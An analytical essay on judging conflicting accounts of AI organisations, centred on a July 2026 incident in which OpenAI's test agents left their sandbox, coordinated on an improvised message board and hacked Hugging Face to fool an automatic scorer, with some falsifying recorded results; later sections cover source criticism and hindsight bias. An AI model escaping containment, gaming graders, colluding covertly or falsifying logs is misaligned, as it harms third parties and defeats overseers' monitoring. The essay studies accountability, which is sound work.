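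Oxford said that it regularly reviews how it organises research and had decided to close the institute after such a review. It praised the institute's contribution but did not say what was wrong with it. This statement is vaguer than anything in Sandberg's report and doesn't contradict him. Press coverage also mentioned a racist email that the institute's director, Nick Bostrom, had written in the 1990s and apologised for in January 2023. The email can't explain the 2020 freeze, though it may have made the institute harder to defend later. Faculty minutes from 2020 would show what the philosophers objected to. Without them, readers have Sandberg's detailed complaint but only a polite sentence from Oxford, which makes it easy to side with him before hearing the faculty's reasons.

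Very small organisations can leave even fewer accounts to compare. Søren Elverlin founded a start-up, AISafety.com, to work on alignment, and explained its failure in *Lessons from the Failed Alignment Startup AISafety.com* (2023). No employee, investor or reporter has published another version, so even if his is accurate, readers can't find out what he didn't notice about his own decisions. He gained little by writing it, except perhaps the goodwill of future funders, and other founders can learn from it. But the lack of a contradicting account is not a good reason to rate it above Anthropic's.

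### What 17 experts thought had gone wrong

Early in 2024 Euan McLean interviewed 17 people who worked on AI safety about how advanced AI might develop, what could go wrong and what their field should do. He published their answers to one of his questions as *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* The interviews were open conversations, so someone who didn't mention a mistake might still have agreed that it was one. The sample was also small and not random, and McLean grouped the answers into themes himself. Nearly all the interviewees were still in the field, so the interviews largely left out people who had given up on it in disgust or had never found it convincing.

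Even so, the interviews are useful because the experts were criticising a whole movement and did not have to defend one organisation's record. The table lists their main answers next to the closest admission from the organisations discussed above.

| Mistake named in the interviews | Closest admission by an organisation or its staff |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on theoretical arguments | MIRI gave up its main research programme, but did not blame theory as such |
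| Being too insular | Sandberg, on the Future of Humanity Institute's neglect of its relations with Oxford |
| Putting people off with strange or extreme views | None |
| Supporting the leading AI companies | None |
| Too little independent thinking | None, though Taylor described related pressures at MIRI |
| Neglecting policy | MIRI moved into policy in 2024 |
| Calling for an unhelpful pause in AI development | Karnofsky regretted the impression that Anthropic would pause alone, which is a narrower point |

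The organisations admitted mistakes in their methods much more readily than mistakes about their purpose. MIRI could abandon a research programme and Anthropic could rewrite a policy without asking whether they should exist. Anthropic is itself a leading AI company, so it can't easily call support for such companies a mistake. Its founders believed that careful people should be among those building the most advanced AI, and Karnofsky's whole case for the new policy assumes that the company must stay near the front. Coxon rejected that assumption when he resigned. Hubinger agreed with him about nearly everything else but did not discuss that assumption in his reply.

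The experts' list is not a neutral standard either. Some of the experts thought calling for a pause had been a mistake, but MIRI now wants governments to halt the most dangerous work and Coxon has suggested a temporary ban. Whether Anthropic's own pause proves wise will depend partly on what its competitors release during it.

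## What do four accounts of OpenAI's 2026 Hugging Face incident each leave out?

In July 2026, AI models left the restricted environment where OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't realise that its models were responsible until 20 July.

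By the end of September, OpenAI had published a retrospective, outside investigators had examined the models' behaviour, and staff and critics had offered their own explanations. All were writing about recent events, so fading memory explains less of the disagreement than in the older cases.

### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI (2026) first took responsibility on 21 July, in a post titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title made the attacker sound like a helper. The post dwelt on how capable the models were, and encouraged security teams to apply for access to them. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*

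Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave journalists a similar explanation that week. He said the incident was "indicative of just the moment that we're in" and showed how good the company's models were at cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face indicative of the* (2026). OpenAI was still investigating, so he had reason to avoid details, but attributing the incident to the moment drew attention away from OpenAI's own decisions.

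OpenAI was much more critical of itself a month later, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) that the incident "should never have occurred". The company attributed the models' behaviour partly to training, which had sometimes rewarded cheating and had produced models that rarely gave up. Many of the test's tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93 percent of the tasks that the models discussed with one another.

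OpenAI also blamed its own safeguards. It had not applied the protections in its public products to all its internal tests. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests.

Switching off some protections made sense, because a filter that blocks hacking would stop OpenAI from measuring how well a model can hack. But monitors can watch a test without interfering, so this doesn't explain why they were missing. In a technical report published the same day, OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring more on its staff's use of coding agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) than on research, but didn't explain why.

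The August documents also corrected the misleading impression that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face itself. Readers could easily have got that impression in July, when OpenAI described the attack and then wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI learned what had happened through an alert on 19 July about the models' activity inside its own systems.

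### The warnings before the attack

The most damaging admission in the August post is that an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet in late May, although OpenAI had meant to keep agents isolated. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared software service. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

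The post leaves out another warning, which appears only in the technical report. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

People responding to the June security alert had found the message board themselves, and their leaders still didn't know about it eight days later. Someone who read only the post might miss this and conclude that a research team had noticed something odd and failed to tell the security staff. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote on X in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point" and that the problem was obvious with hindsight. He may have described his own knowledge accurately, but some of the company's responders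 did know about the board.

Even so, the 27 June decision was more defensible than it looks now. The staff were examining a hacking test, in which strange network activity might seem normal. They apparently didn't know that agents had gained administrator control of the software service a day earlier, since OpenAI describes finding evidence of this only on 5 July.

OpenAI's decision to restart the tests is harder to defend. By then its staff knew that agents had seized control of a system they were only supposed to use for installing software. The staff rebuilt that system, blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a weakness that OpenAI says nobody had known about. The company could not have predicted that flaw, but it had just seen the agents find and exploit an unknown one. OpenAI doesn't say who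 approved the restart or whether anyone argued for waiting.

OpenAI's two August documents give different dates for the end of the repair. The post's timeline gives 8 July, while the technical report records the rebuilt service coming online early on 6 July. The outside investigators also refer to 6 July, so that date is probably right. A reader who relied on the post's timeline would wrongly think that OpenAI had restarted the tests before repairing the service.

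The documents also differ in how much fault OpenAI accepts. In the post, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report it wrote "could have", admitting only that an earlier response was possible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Fortune both quoted the weaker version. Lawyers may have preferred "could" because attorneys general from 15 states had already asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, but the company has not explained the difference.

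### Would OpenAI's remedies have worked?

OpenAI says that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This estimate probably benefits from hindsight. OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and it doesn't say how much the system it tested relied on those improvements.

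An alert also helps only if people act on it. The staff who responded on 27 June had two weeks to act, far longer than the new monitors would have given them, but they let the test continue. OpenAI's rule change may therefore matter more than the monitors. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was real, so this rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert among the most severe.

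OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. This suggests the rules were unclear in June and July, though the company doesn't say so directly.

In its most disruptive response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also moved staff to security and safety work. In late August some work was resuming, but its largest planned training run was still on hold. These steps slowed OpenAI down in a competitive market. That makes them better evidence that it took the incident seriously than anything it wrote about lessons learned, but they don't show that it had taken the earlier warnings seriously.

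### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI invited three outsiders to study the models' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Greenblatt was unlikely to go easy on the company, since in July he had published a list of 13 questions about the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (2026).

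In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described what they found in six days at OpenAI over three visits. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report calls the incident "an outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. The circumstances may have been rare, but joining in was normal once they arose, since more than 90 percent of the agents already established on the board when the attack began soon took part.

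The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and the test. They could not assess the company's safeguards, internal investigation or planned remedies, or examine how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The inquiry therefore provides no independent judgement on OpenAI's conduct, and the lack of findings about its managers is not evidence that they did well.

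OpenAI had asked the investigators whether the test itself contributed to the bad behaviour. The question was sensible, and they answered that it did, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. That answer also shifts some of the blame to the outside researchers who designed the test, but OpenAI chose to run it with tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to continue for days.

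Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, wrote that OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. The inquiry's formal period began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators saw just one transcript (a record of an agent's reasoning and actions) from before the service was rebuilt, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. Forlini's dates describe the evidence well but obscure an important gap in the inquiry. Its questions did not cover how OpenAI responded to the alert of 27 June, even though the alert fell within the formal period.

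### Who controlled the inquiry's report?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators negotiated one protection, which required a statement at the top of the report disclosing whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides couldn't agree how to describe. The published statement says that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it.

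Some of the removals they noted are substantial. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It cited intellectual property, which is plausible, because competitors would like to know how OpenAI trains such persistent models. But the same information would help outsiders judge whether the training had been reckless.

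OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admitted in a footnote that worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. The admission is valuable because readers could not have detected this pressure from the findings alone. METR depends on companies for access, so it has a reason to be tactful even without being asked.

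There is a good case for accepting such terms. OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in their data. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. If they had insisted on examining the managers' decisions as well, OpenAI might have refused the whole inquiry. They also published their own report, including the inquiry's terms and limits, whereas OpenAI released only its own summary of the WilmerHale review.

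There was so much material that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They found that it made mistakes and described some of the agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Where the two reports conflict

OpenAI and the investigators gave different reasons for the attack. In July OpenAI wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were intent on finding solutions to the test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In August OpenAI described the agents' interest in the scorer, but still listed looking up solutions as a primary reason for the attack. OpenAI gave its July explanation a day after it connected its models to the attack, and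 that explanation was at least too confident.

Another conflict affects whether OpenAI's remedies can be trusted. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those they had, in which agents had falsified the recorded results of some of their actions. These falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see.

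Both findings could be correct if the monitors read different logs from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators, but OpenAI doesn't explain this. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it was published, and their terms didn't cover checking its claims. If agents can falsify what the monitors read, a plan that relies on more monitoring has a serious weakness. But the agents left their reasoning intact, so a monitor that reads it might still catch them.

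### What staff said about deadlines

Neither of OpenAI's August documents mentions pressure to release models as a cause, but current and former employees told Wired that competitive pressure had crowded out safety work. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, called for a change of culture. David Robinson also cited the Hugging Face breach in the essay he published when he resigned, as Bot Mutiny noted.

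The most specific evidence came from a New York Times investigation, which The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't doing enough about security. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that OpenAI could release its models on time. If the executives gave a reason, "overruled" would be more accurate than the headline's "ignored". It would also be worse for OpenAI, because it would mean the executives had considered the warning and put the schedule first.

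The employees wrote these emails before anyone knew what would happen, but the emails don't prove that deadlines caused the attack. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never intended to release, so that model had no launch date to meet. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released around the time of the incident, also took part and ran in the same test environment. A rush to test one product could have left that environment less secure for everything else OpenAI ran in it.

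Staff complaints about competition are less precise. Almost every AI company faces competitive pressure, so an employee can blame it for nearly any failure. To show that it mattered here, someone would have to identify a safeguard that OpenAI postponed for lack of time. The monitors that OpenAI admits were missing may be one, but no one has shown that they were missing because of a deadline.

### What outside critics wanted to know

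Some AI safety experts argued that the models might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required a pause in development, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). On 25 July, the day that article appeared, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype, the main model involved, as its technical report later disclosed. But OpenAI hasn't said whether its policy required the pause or whether the prototype had crossed the threshold. In August it wrote only that its coming Astra models might have hacking abilities at the critical level.

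Security researchers said the attack was noisy and used old techniques, and that OpenAI should have stopped it, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*. OpenAI had called the incident unprecedented. If the researchers are right, OpenAI's mistake was not following familiar security practices, and stressing the models' brilliance makes the company look less negligent than it was.

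The technical report gives both sides some support. The scale and coordination of the attack were new, and the agents found weaknesses that nobody had known about, which is difficult even for skilled people. But some of the mistakes that made the attack easier were not new. OpenAI had given many separate tests the same login for the software service, which it stopped doing in July, and it concluded that basic measures such as isolating systems were as vital as ever.

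Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including details of the attack for others to study, and for $100 million worth of computing to build better defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. His company was the victim, but it was also working with OpenAI on the investigation, and OpenAI's July post included a friendly quotation from him. He also had a commercial interest in openness, because Hugging Face's business is sharing AI models.

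Forlini compared the August reports and noted that OpenAI still had not published the instructions it gave the agents, and that its technical report, unlike Hugging Face's account of the attack, contained no code. The investigators did not reproduce the instructions in full, but they reported that the instructions required agents to use one particular method, with a warning that they would fail if they used any other. This helps OpenAI a little, since it shows that the company hadn't simply told the agents to succeed at any cost.

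Forlini also wrote that OpenAI had left out the agents' messages to one another. The technical report contains very few, but the post that OpenAI published the same day quotes several, along with passages of the agents' reasoning. The post does not mention the June alert, however, which appears only in the technical report.

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Staff and former staff | Outside critics |
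|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Warnings in late May and on 27 June; attack from 11 to 13 July; discovery on 19 and 20 July | Formally 26 June to 13 July; nearly all the evidence is from 7 July onwards | Warning emails months before the incident | Mostly comments made in July, before the reports appeared |
| Causes | Training that rewarded cheating; impossible tasks; missing safeguards and monitors | Impossible tasks; a wish to fool the scorer; agents' readiness to help one another | Release deadlines and competition | Poor basic security; possible failure to follow company policy |
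| Responsibility | The company, with no decision-maker named | Outside the inquiry's terms | Top executives | OpenAI as a company |
| Remedies | Stronger isolation, more monitoring, clearer authority to stop tests and a training pause | Outside the inquiry's terms | A change of culture | A pause, fuller disclosure and money for defence |

### What remains unexplained

The staff accounts describe the pressure to release models on time, which is the most important thing missing from OpenAI's retrospective. The investigators detail how the agents reasoned and how many joined the attack, which the retrospective also leaves out. Neither group explains why the people who knew about the message board in May and June failed to make their leaders understand it. When a reporter asked about this, an OpenAI spokesperson repeated that some signals could have led to an earlier response.

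The possible reasons imply different mistakes. The staff may have thought the agents' behaviour was harmless, in which case OpenAI had not taught them what to look for. They may have reported it to someone who did nothing. Or they may have kept quiet because they expected executives to put the schedule first, as the two employees who sent the emails had found. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing the practices that shaped its response, so it may know more than it has published.

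OpenAI reorganised its safety teams that July, which could also have left it unclear who should act on an alert. The company didn't discuss the reorganisation in its August documents, and the investigators' terms excluded it. The reorganisation may have had no effect, since the first warning came in May.

The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is the most important one still unexplained. OpenAI's documents don't identify who made it, the inquiry did not cover it, and the two employees' emails date from months earlier. The approval for the restart, and any messages about whether to wait, would show what the decision-makers knew and whether a release date influenced them.

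## How should a reader weigh accounts that conflict?

Historians try to judge each statement separately rather than accept one person's whole story, because a witness can be right about one thing and wrong about another. In a routine called source criticism, they ask of each statement where the document came from, how its author could have known what it says, and what reasons the author had to slant the truth.

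For accounts of AI organisations, the routine can have seven steps:

1. Split each account into single claims.
2. Work out whether the author saw the thing or only heard about it.
3. Date the claim, and note what the author had learned by then.
4. Look for a contemporaneous record, meaning a document written at the time of the events.
5. Ask what the author stood to gain or lose by making the claim.
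6. Check whether the sources that agree are independent of one another.
7. Look for people who could have spoken but are silent.

Motives come fifth because a reader who starts with them can easily find a reason to dismiss anyone. Sociologists of religion argued for decades over whether to dismiss a whole class of witnesses because of their motives.

### Can former members be believed?

In the early 1970s many young people in North America joined groups such as the Hare Krishnas and the Children of God. Some parents hired "deprogrammers", who took members away, often by force, and talked them out of their new beliefs. *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017) describes the case of Linda Epstein, a 19-year-old in Toronto. After three nights with deprogrammers in 1975, she signed a prepared statement saying that she would have killed her parents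 if the Hare Krishnas' leaders had ordered it. By the end of the year she had rejoined the group, and she later said she had signed under duress.

Cases like hers gave scholars good reason to be careful. Some went further and treated all hostile former members as unreliable. The Oxford sociologist Bryan Wilson put this most strongly in his 1994 pamphlet *Apostates and New Religious Movements*, arguing that neither researchers nor courts could readily regard such a person as "a creditable or reliable source of evidence". A former member has to explain both why he joined and why he left, so he has a motive to say that the group tricked him, and newspapers reward the most lurid version. A researcher who has spent three well-paid years at an AI company he now calls reckless has a similar problem.

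Kent and Swanson tested Wilson's rule against two court cases. In Britain in 1995, a grandmother sought custody of a child whose mother belonged to the Children of God. The judge, Alan Ward, knew that some of the former members who testified were campaigning against the group. He believed one of them, KJ, largely because she gave a lot of detail and passed up several chances to make the group look worse. Another former member described an exorcism so extreme that he began to doubt her. Later he read the group's own transcript of the event and found that her account had been moderate.

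Ward found current members less truthful than former members. In a video made for an Australian court, someone asked children whether they had heard of "silence restrictions", a punishment that forbade them to speak. One boy who had been through it kept quiet, and later explained that he was embarrassed.

The other case concerned the Gentle Wind Project, an American group that sold "healing instruments". Two people who had left after 17 years said it had never done the scientific studies it advertised. The group sued them and eventually settled. In 2006, its leaders accepted a court order that found they had misrepresented the testing.

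These cases disprove a blanket rule, but they can't show how often former members are right, because Kent and Swanson chose them. Other scholars had criticised Kent for relying on former members, so he was also defending his own methods. The article also mistakenly calls RD, a witness whom Ward found histrionic, a current member, which helps its argument. Ward listed him among the grandmother's witnesses, so he was testifying against the group. Readers should treat Wilson's pamphlet with similar caution because, according to Kent and Swanson, Scientology published it.

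James Beckford, another sociologist, took a middle position in a 1985 book that both sides quote. Kent and Swanson cite his remark that former members' accounts are not all "atrocity tales". Thomas, in *Insider Knowledge*, quotes his warning that these accounts "could not serve simply as factual resources". Both remarks fit Ward's approach, which was to listen to hostile witnesses and look for outside evidence to check their testimony against.

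What people say about a group also varies with whom they associate with afterwards. Lewis reports in *Post-Involvement Attitudes* that former members with more exposure to anti-cult ideas after leaving were much more likely to hold hostile views of the group. The exposure may have made them hostile, or the angriest people may have sought it out. A reader should therefore check whether a former AI researcher now works for a competitor or a watchdog. The same caution applies to people who stay, since they spend their days with others who chose to stay.

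### Splitting a story into claims

A former employee might write, "Managers starved my team of chips because they never cared about safety, and it ruined our research." This sentence makes at least four claims: the team asked for chips, managers refused, the refusals damaged the research, and the managers didn't care about safety. The employee probably saw the first two happen. The third depends on an estimate of what the team would otherwise have achieved, and the fourth is a guess. Even if the managers did care about safety, they may still have refused the requests.

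Readers can find it hard to tell what an author saw, because people often write "we knew" about things that only some of them knew. Job titles and employment dates help. Someone who left in April can't have witnessed a meeting in June, though a friend who was there may have described it to them accurately.

The longer the gap between an event and an author's account of it, the more time the author has had to learn more, forget details or discuss it with other people. A record written at the time avoids most of this problem, but it isn't necessarily true. Launch announcements are advertising, and executives who expect lawsuits choose their words carefully in emails. Such a record can still show what somebody wrote before knowing the outcome.

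### What a claim is worth

A reader can judge how much a claim should change their mind by asking how many times more likely the source would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. The reader can then multiply the odds they gave the claim beforehand by this ratio to get the new odds.

A statement against interest, one that damages its author, deserves more trust because it is much less likely to be made when it is false. To use invented numbers, a company might announce that a launch went well 90 percent of the time when it had, and 80 percent of the time when it hadn't. The ratio is only about 1.1, so the announcement is very weak evidence, even if it is true. The same company might admit to ignoring a warning 30 percent of the time when it had ignored one, and 2 percent of the time when it hadn't. That ratio is 15, so the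 admission is much stronger evidence.

However, speaking against one's own interests adds credibility only if the speaker really loses something by it. A company can gain from admitting a fault it has already fixed, and a resigning employee may be moving to a better-paid job where a principled exit is good publicity. Even a real loss is better evidence that the speaker believes the account than that the account is accurate.

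### Six sources or one

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of six former employees has a 60 percent chance of saying "managers refused our requests" if it is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. Each statement then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the six are independent, their combined ratio is 3⁶, or 729. A reader who began with even odds should end at 729 to 1, or about a 99.9 percent probability that the claim is true.

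Now suppose that only one of the six knew anything and the other five are repeating what she told them. The five would say the same thing whether she was right or wrong, so each of their statements has a likelihood ratio of one. Together the six statements multiply the odds by only three, which should leave the reader 75 percent sure, so quoting all six makes the story look much better supported than it is.

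Real colleagues usually fall between these extremes. If the six form two groups of three, and each group has settled on a shared version, the multiplier is nine. Readers can look for signs of a common origin, such as the same anecdote, unusual phrase or mistake. For example, several outsiders left out the words "secured to date" when describing OpenAI's compute pledge. Their agreement doesn't confirm what OpenAI promised, because they were all describing the same announcement.

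Accounts are more likely to be independent if their authors worked in different departments, left at different times or dislike one another. Agreement between opponents is especially useful. For example, Helen Toner and WilmerHale, which had criticised her board, both said that product safety was not the main reason for Altman's dismissal.

### How many critics should a reader expect?

Even a well-run organisation has some unhappy staff. Suppose each member of a team of 25 has a 30 percent chance of becoming a public critic if the organisation is badly run, and a 15 percent chance if it is well run. The chance that nobody becomes a critic is 0.7^25, or about 0.01 percent, in the bad case and 0.85^25, or about 1.7 percent, in the good case. At least one critic is almost certain either way, so a reader who finds one learns almost nothing about how the organisation is run.

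The number of critics is much more informative, as this table shows for the same invented team.

| Critics in the team of 25 | Chance if badly run | Chance if well run | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.99% | 98% | 1.02 |
| At least 3 | 99% | 75% | 1.3 |
| At least 5 | 91% | 32% | 2.9 |
| At least 8 | 49% | 2.5% | 19 |

The calculation assumes that people make up their minds separately. If one admired colleague can persuade seven others to speak out, eight critics are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. A large organisation will also probably have at least one critic, even if critics are rare. If each of 1,000 employees independently has a 1 percent chance of being a critic, the chance of at least one is above 99.99 percent.

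Almost any organisation will produce someone who calls its culture good and someone who calls it bad, and even a badly run company can find a contented employee to praise it. Counting the witnesses on each side therefore doesn't help. Readers should give more weight to detailed accounts, whether favourable or critical, because far fewer organisations will produce someone who can name the date of a meeting, what was requested and who turned it down.

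### When silence is evidence

In the example of the six former employees, each would support the claim 60 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. A seventh who could speak freely but doesn't support the claim should therefore halve the odds that it is true, because that would happen 40 percent of the time if the claim were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false.

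That changes if a contract threatens the seventh person's savings. Suppose he would speak only 3 percent of the time if the claim were true and 1 percent if it were false. The ratio for his silence becomes 97 to 99, or 0.98, so his silence is almost no evidence against the claim. OpenAI's old exit contracts put many of its former staff in this position.

An organisation's silence about an accusation can count against it, as OpenAI's did over compute. Silence is weaker evidence if the record that would refute the accusation would also reveal something the organisation has good reason to protect.

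### How knowing the ending changes judgement

All these steps depend on people's judgement of the past, which changes once they know how things turned out. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003) describes the classic 1975 experiments on hindsight bias. He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible endings. He did not tell one group the ending, and he told each of four other groups that a different ending was the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been.

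In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group, the estimated chance of a British victory rose from 34 to 57 percent. The estimates rose even for endings that were incompatible with each other, so the students can't simply have understood the war better.

The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. Those who thought the British had won rated the importance of the officers learning caution after "sharp reverses" at 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1.

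Trying to ignore the ending hardly helped. The average rise was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and 8.7 points when he asked 94 others to guess how students who hadn't been told the ending had answered.

Later researchers have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of repeated experiments, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 participants, finding a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in their main test. Combining all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. The uncertainty range printed beside that figure, 0.07 to 0.37, fits it badly, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski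 and Willham's 1991 review of 122 studies, also found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. Hindsight bias therefore justifies adjusting a claim somewhat, but it is a poor reason to reject one.

The evidence for outcome bias is more consistent. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey gave 20 students 15 medical cases and asked them to rate each decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). A doctor's decision to perform a risky heart operation scored 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher when the outcome was good. Seven of the eight students they asked said outcomes shouldn't count, but those seven still showed the bias.

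People even react to outcomes that never happened. In another of their experiments, 40 people judged a man who took a certain $200 instead of an 80 percent chance of $300. He received $200 however the gamble would have turned out, but on a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a much larger gap than in the 1988 study. Only 44 participants said that outcomes shouldn't count, and they showed the bias too. The experiment used only one case, so the size of the gap may not carry over to company strategy, but the direction probably does.

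### What these biases do to each kind of account

An official retrospective can be too hard or too easy on the company. After a disaster, staff may write that they "should have" noticed a signal that looked ordinary among hundreds of others. If nothing went wrong, as with GPT-2, earlier caution can look foolish even if it was sensible given the evidence at the time. Outcome bias also affects which decisions a company reviews. A company that launches two products despite testers' doubts will probably investigate only the one that fails, and may never ask whether the other launch was just as careless.

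A former employee's account of their departure is more prone to errors of memory. In another study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Between two weeks and six months afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A former employee can similarly remember a passing worry as a warning. Outcome bias may then make their decision to leave look wise and their colleagues' decision to stay look reckless, although none of them knew what would happen.

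Critics usually start from the failure and work backwards. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied why the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the United States, wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". The June 2026 alert at OpenAI now looks clear for the same reason. Outcome bias may also lead a critic to condemn a reasonable gamble because it failed, or praise a company that was careless but lucky.

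A reader evidently needs to do more than decide to be fair. Reading records from the time of the decision first, and later accounts afterwards, should help because the reader then meets the facts in the order the decision-makers did. According to Aiyer and colleagues, earlier research found less outcome bias when people considered the decision-maker's intentions before judging. A reader can also ask whether the same decision would have seemed wrong if it had turned out well.

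### Applying the method to the compute dispute

The claim that OpenAI denied the Superalignment team compute it had promised them has two main parts: that managers refused the team's requests for compute, and that OpenAI already owed the team that compute.

| Question | Managers refused the requests | OpenAI already owed the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Did the author see it? | Leike experienced a shortage; some of Kahn's sources may have only heard of the refusals | Leike co-wrote the pledge |
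| When did the author speak? | May 2024, within days of the break-up | July 2023, before any public dispute |
| Is there a record? | Request logs probably exist, but OpenAI has not published them | The announcement, which gives no yearly schedule |
| What was at stake? | Kahn's sources risked jobs or shares; Leike had his team's record to defend | OpenAI gains from a loose reading and its critics from a strict one |
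| Are the sources independent? | Only partly, since colleagues talk | Everyone is interpreting the same few sentences |
| Who is silent? | OpenAI and the executives whom the sources named | OpenAI, on how it meant to spread the compute |

A cautious reader might count Leike as one source and all of Kahn's anonymous sources together as another. The numbers here are rough and invented, but if each source is three times as likely to report the refusals if they happened as if they didn't, the two together multiply the odds that they happened by nine. If OpenAI's failure to answer doubles that to 18, a reader who began with even odds would be about 95 percent sure.

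The second part, that the compute was already due, is weaker because testimony about refusals can't show what schedule OpenAI had in mind. If a reader is 60 percent sure of it, and the two parts are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57 percent. So a reader can be confident that managers turned the team down and still be unsure that they broke a promise. People who argue about the claim as a whole tend to miss this, and each side can cite good evidence for the part it prefers.

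### Where the method fails

The numbers are guesses, and small changes to them can greatly change the result. Six independent sources multiply the odds by 729 if each has a likelihood ratio of 3, but by only about 11 if each has a ratio of 1.5. Two careful readers could easily disagree about whether an anonymous source deserves a 3 or a 1.5. The arithmetic is more useful for showing which assumption a conclusion depends on than for producing a final percentage.

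Ward could question witnesses, order the group to produce documents and notice when someone avoided an answer. Members of the public can usually only compare accounts that people chose to publish, and if every account leaves out the same meeting, comparing them won't reveal it.

Splitting accounts into claims also favours events that someone can date and check, while some of the worst problems in an organisation are gradual. Staff may stop raising concerns after many small discouragements, each of which would seem minor to an outsider. A former employee who calls the culture broken might be describing this accurately and still have no single claim that a reader could check.

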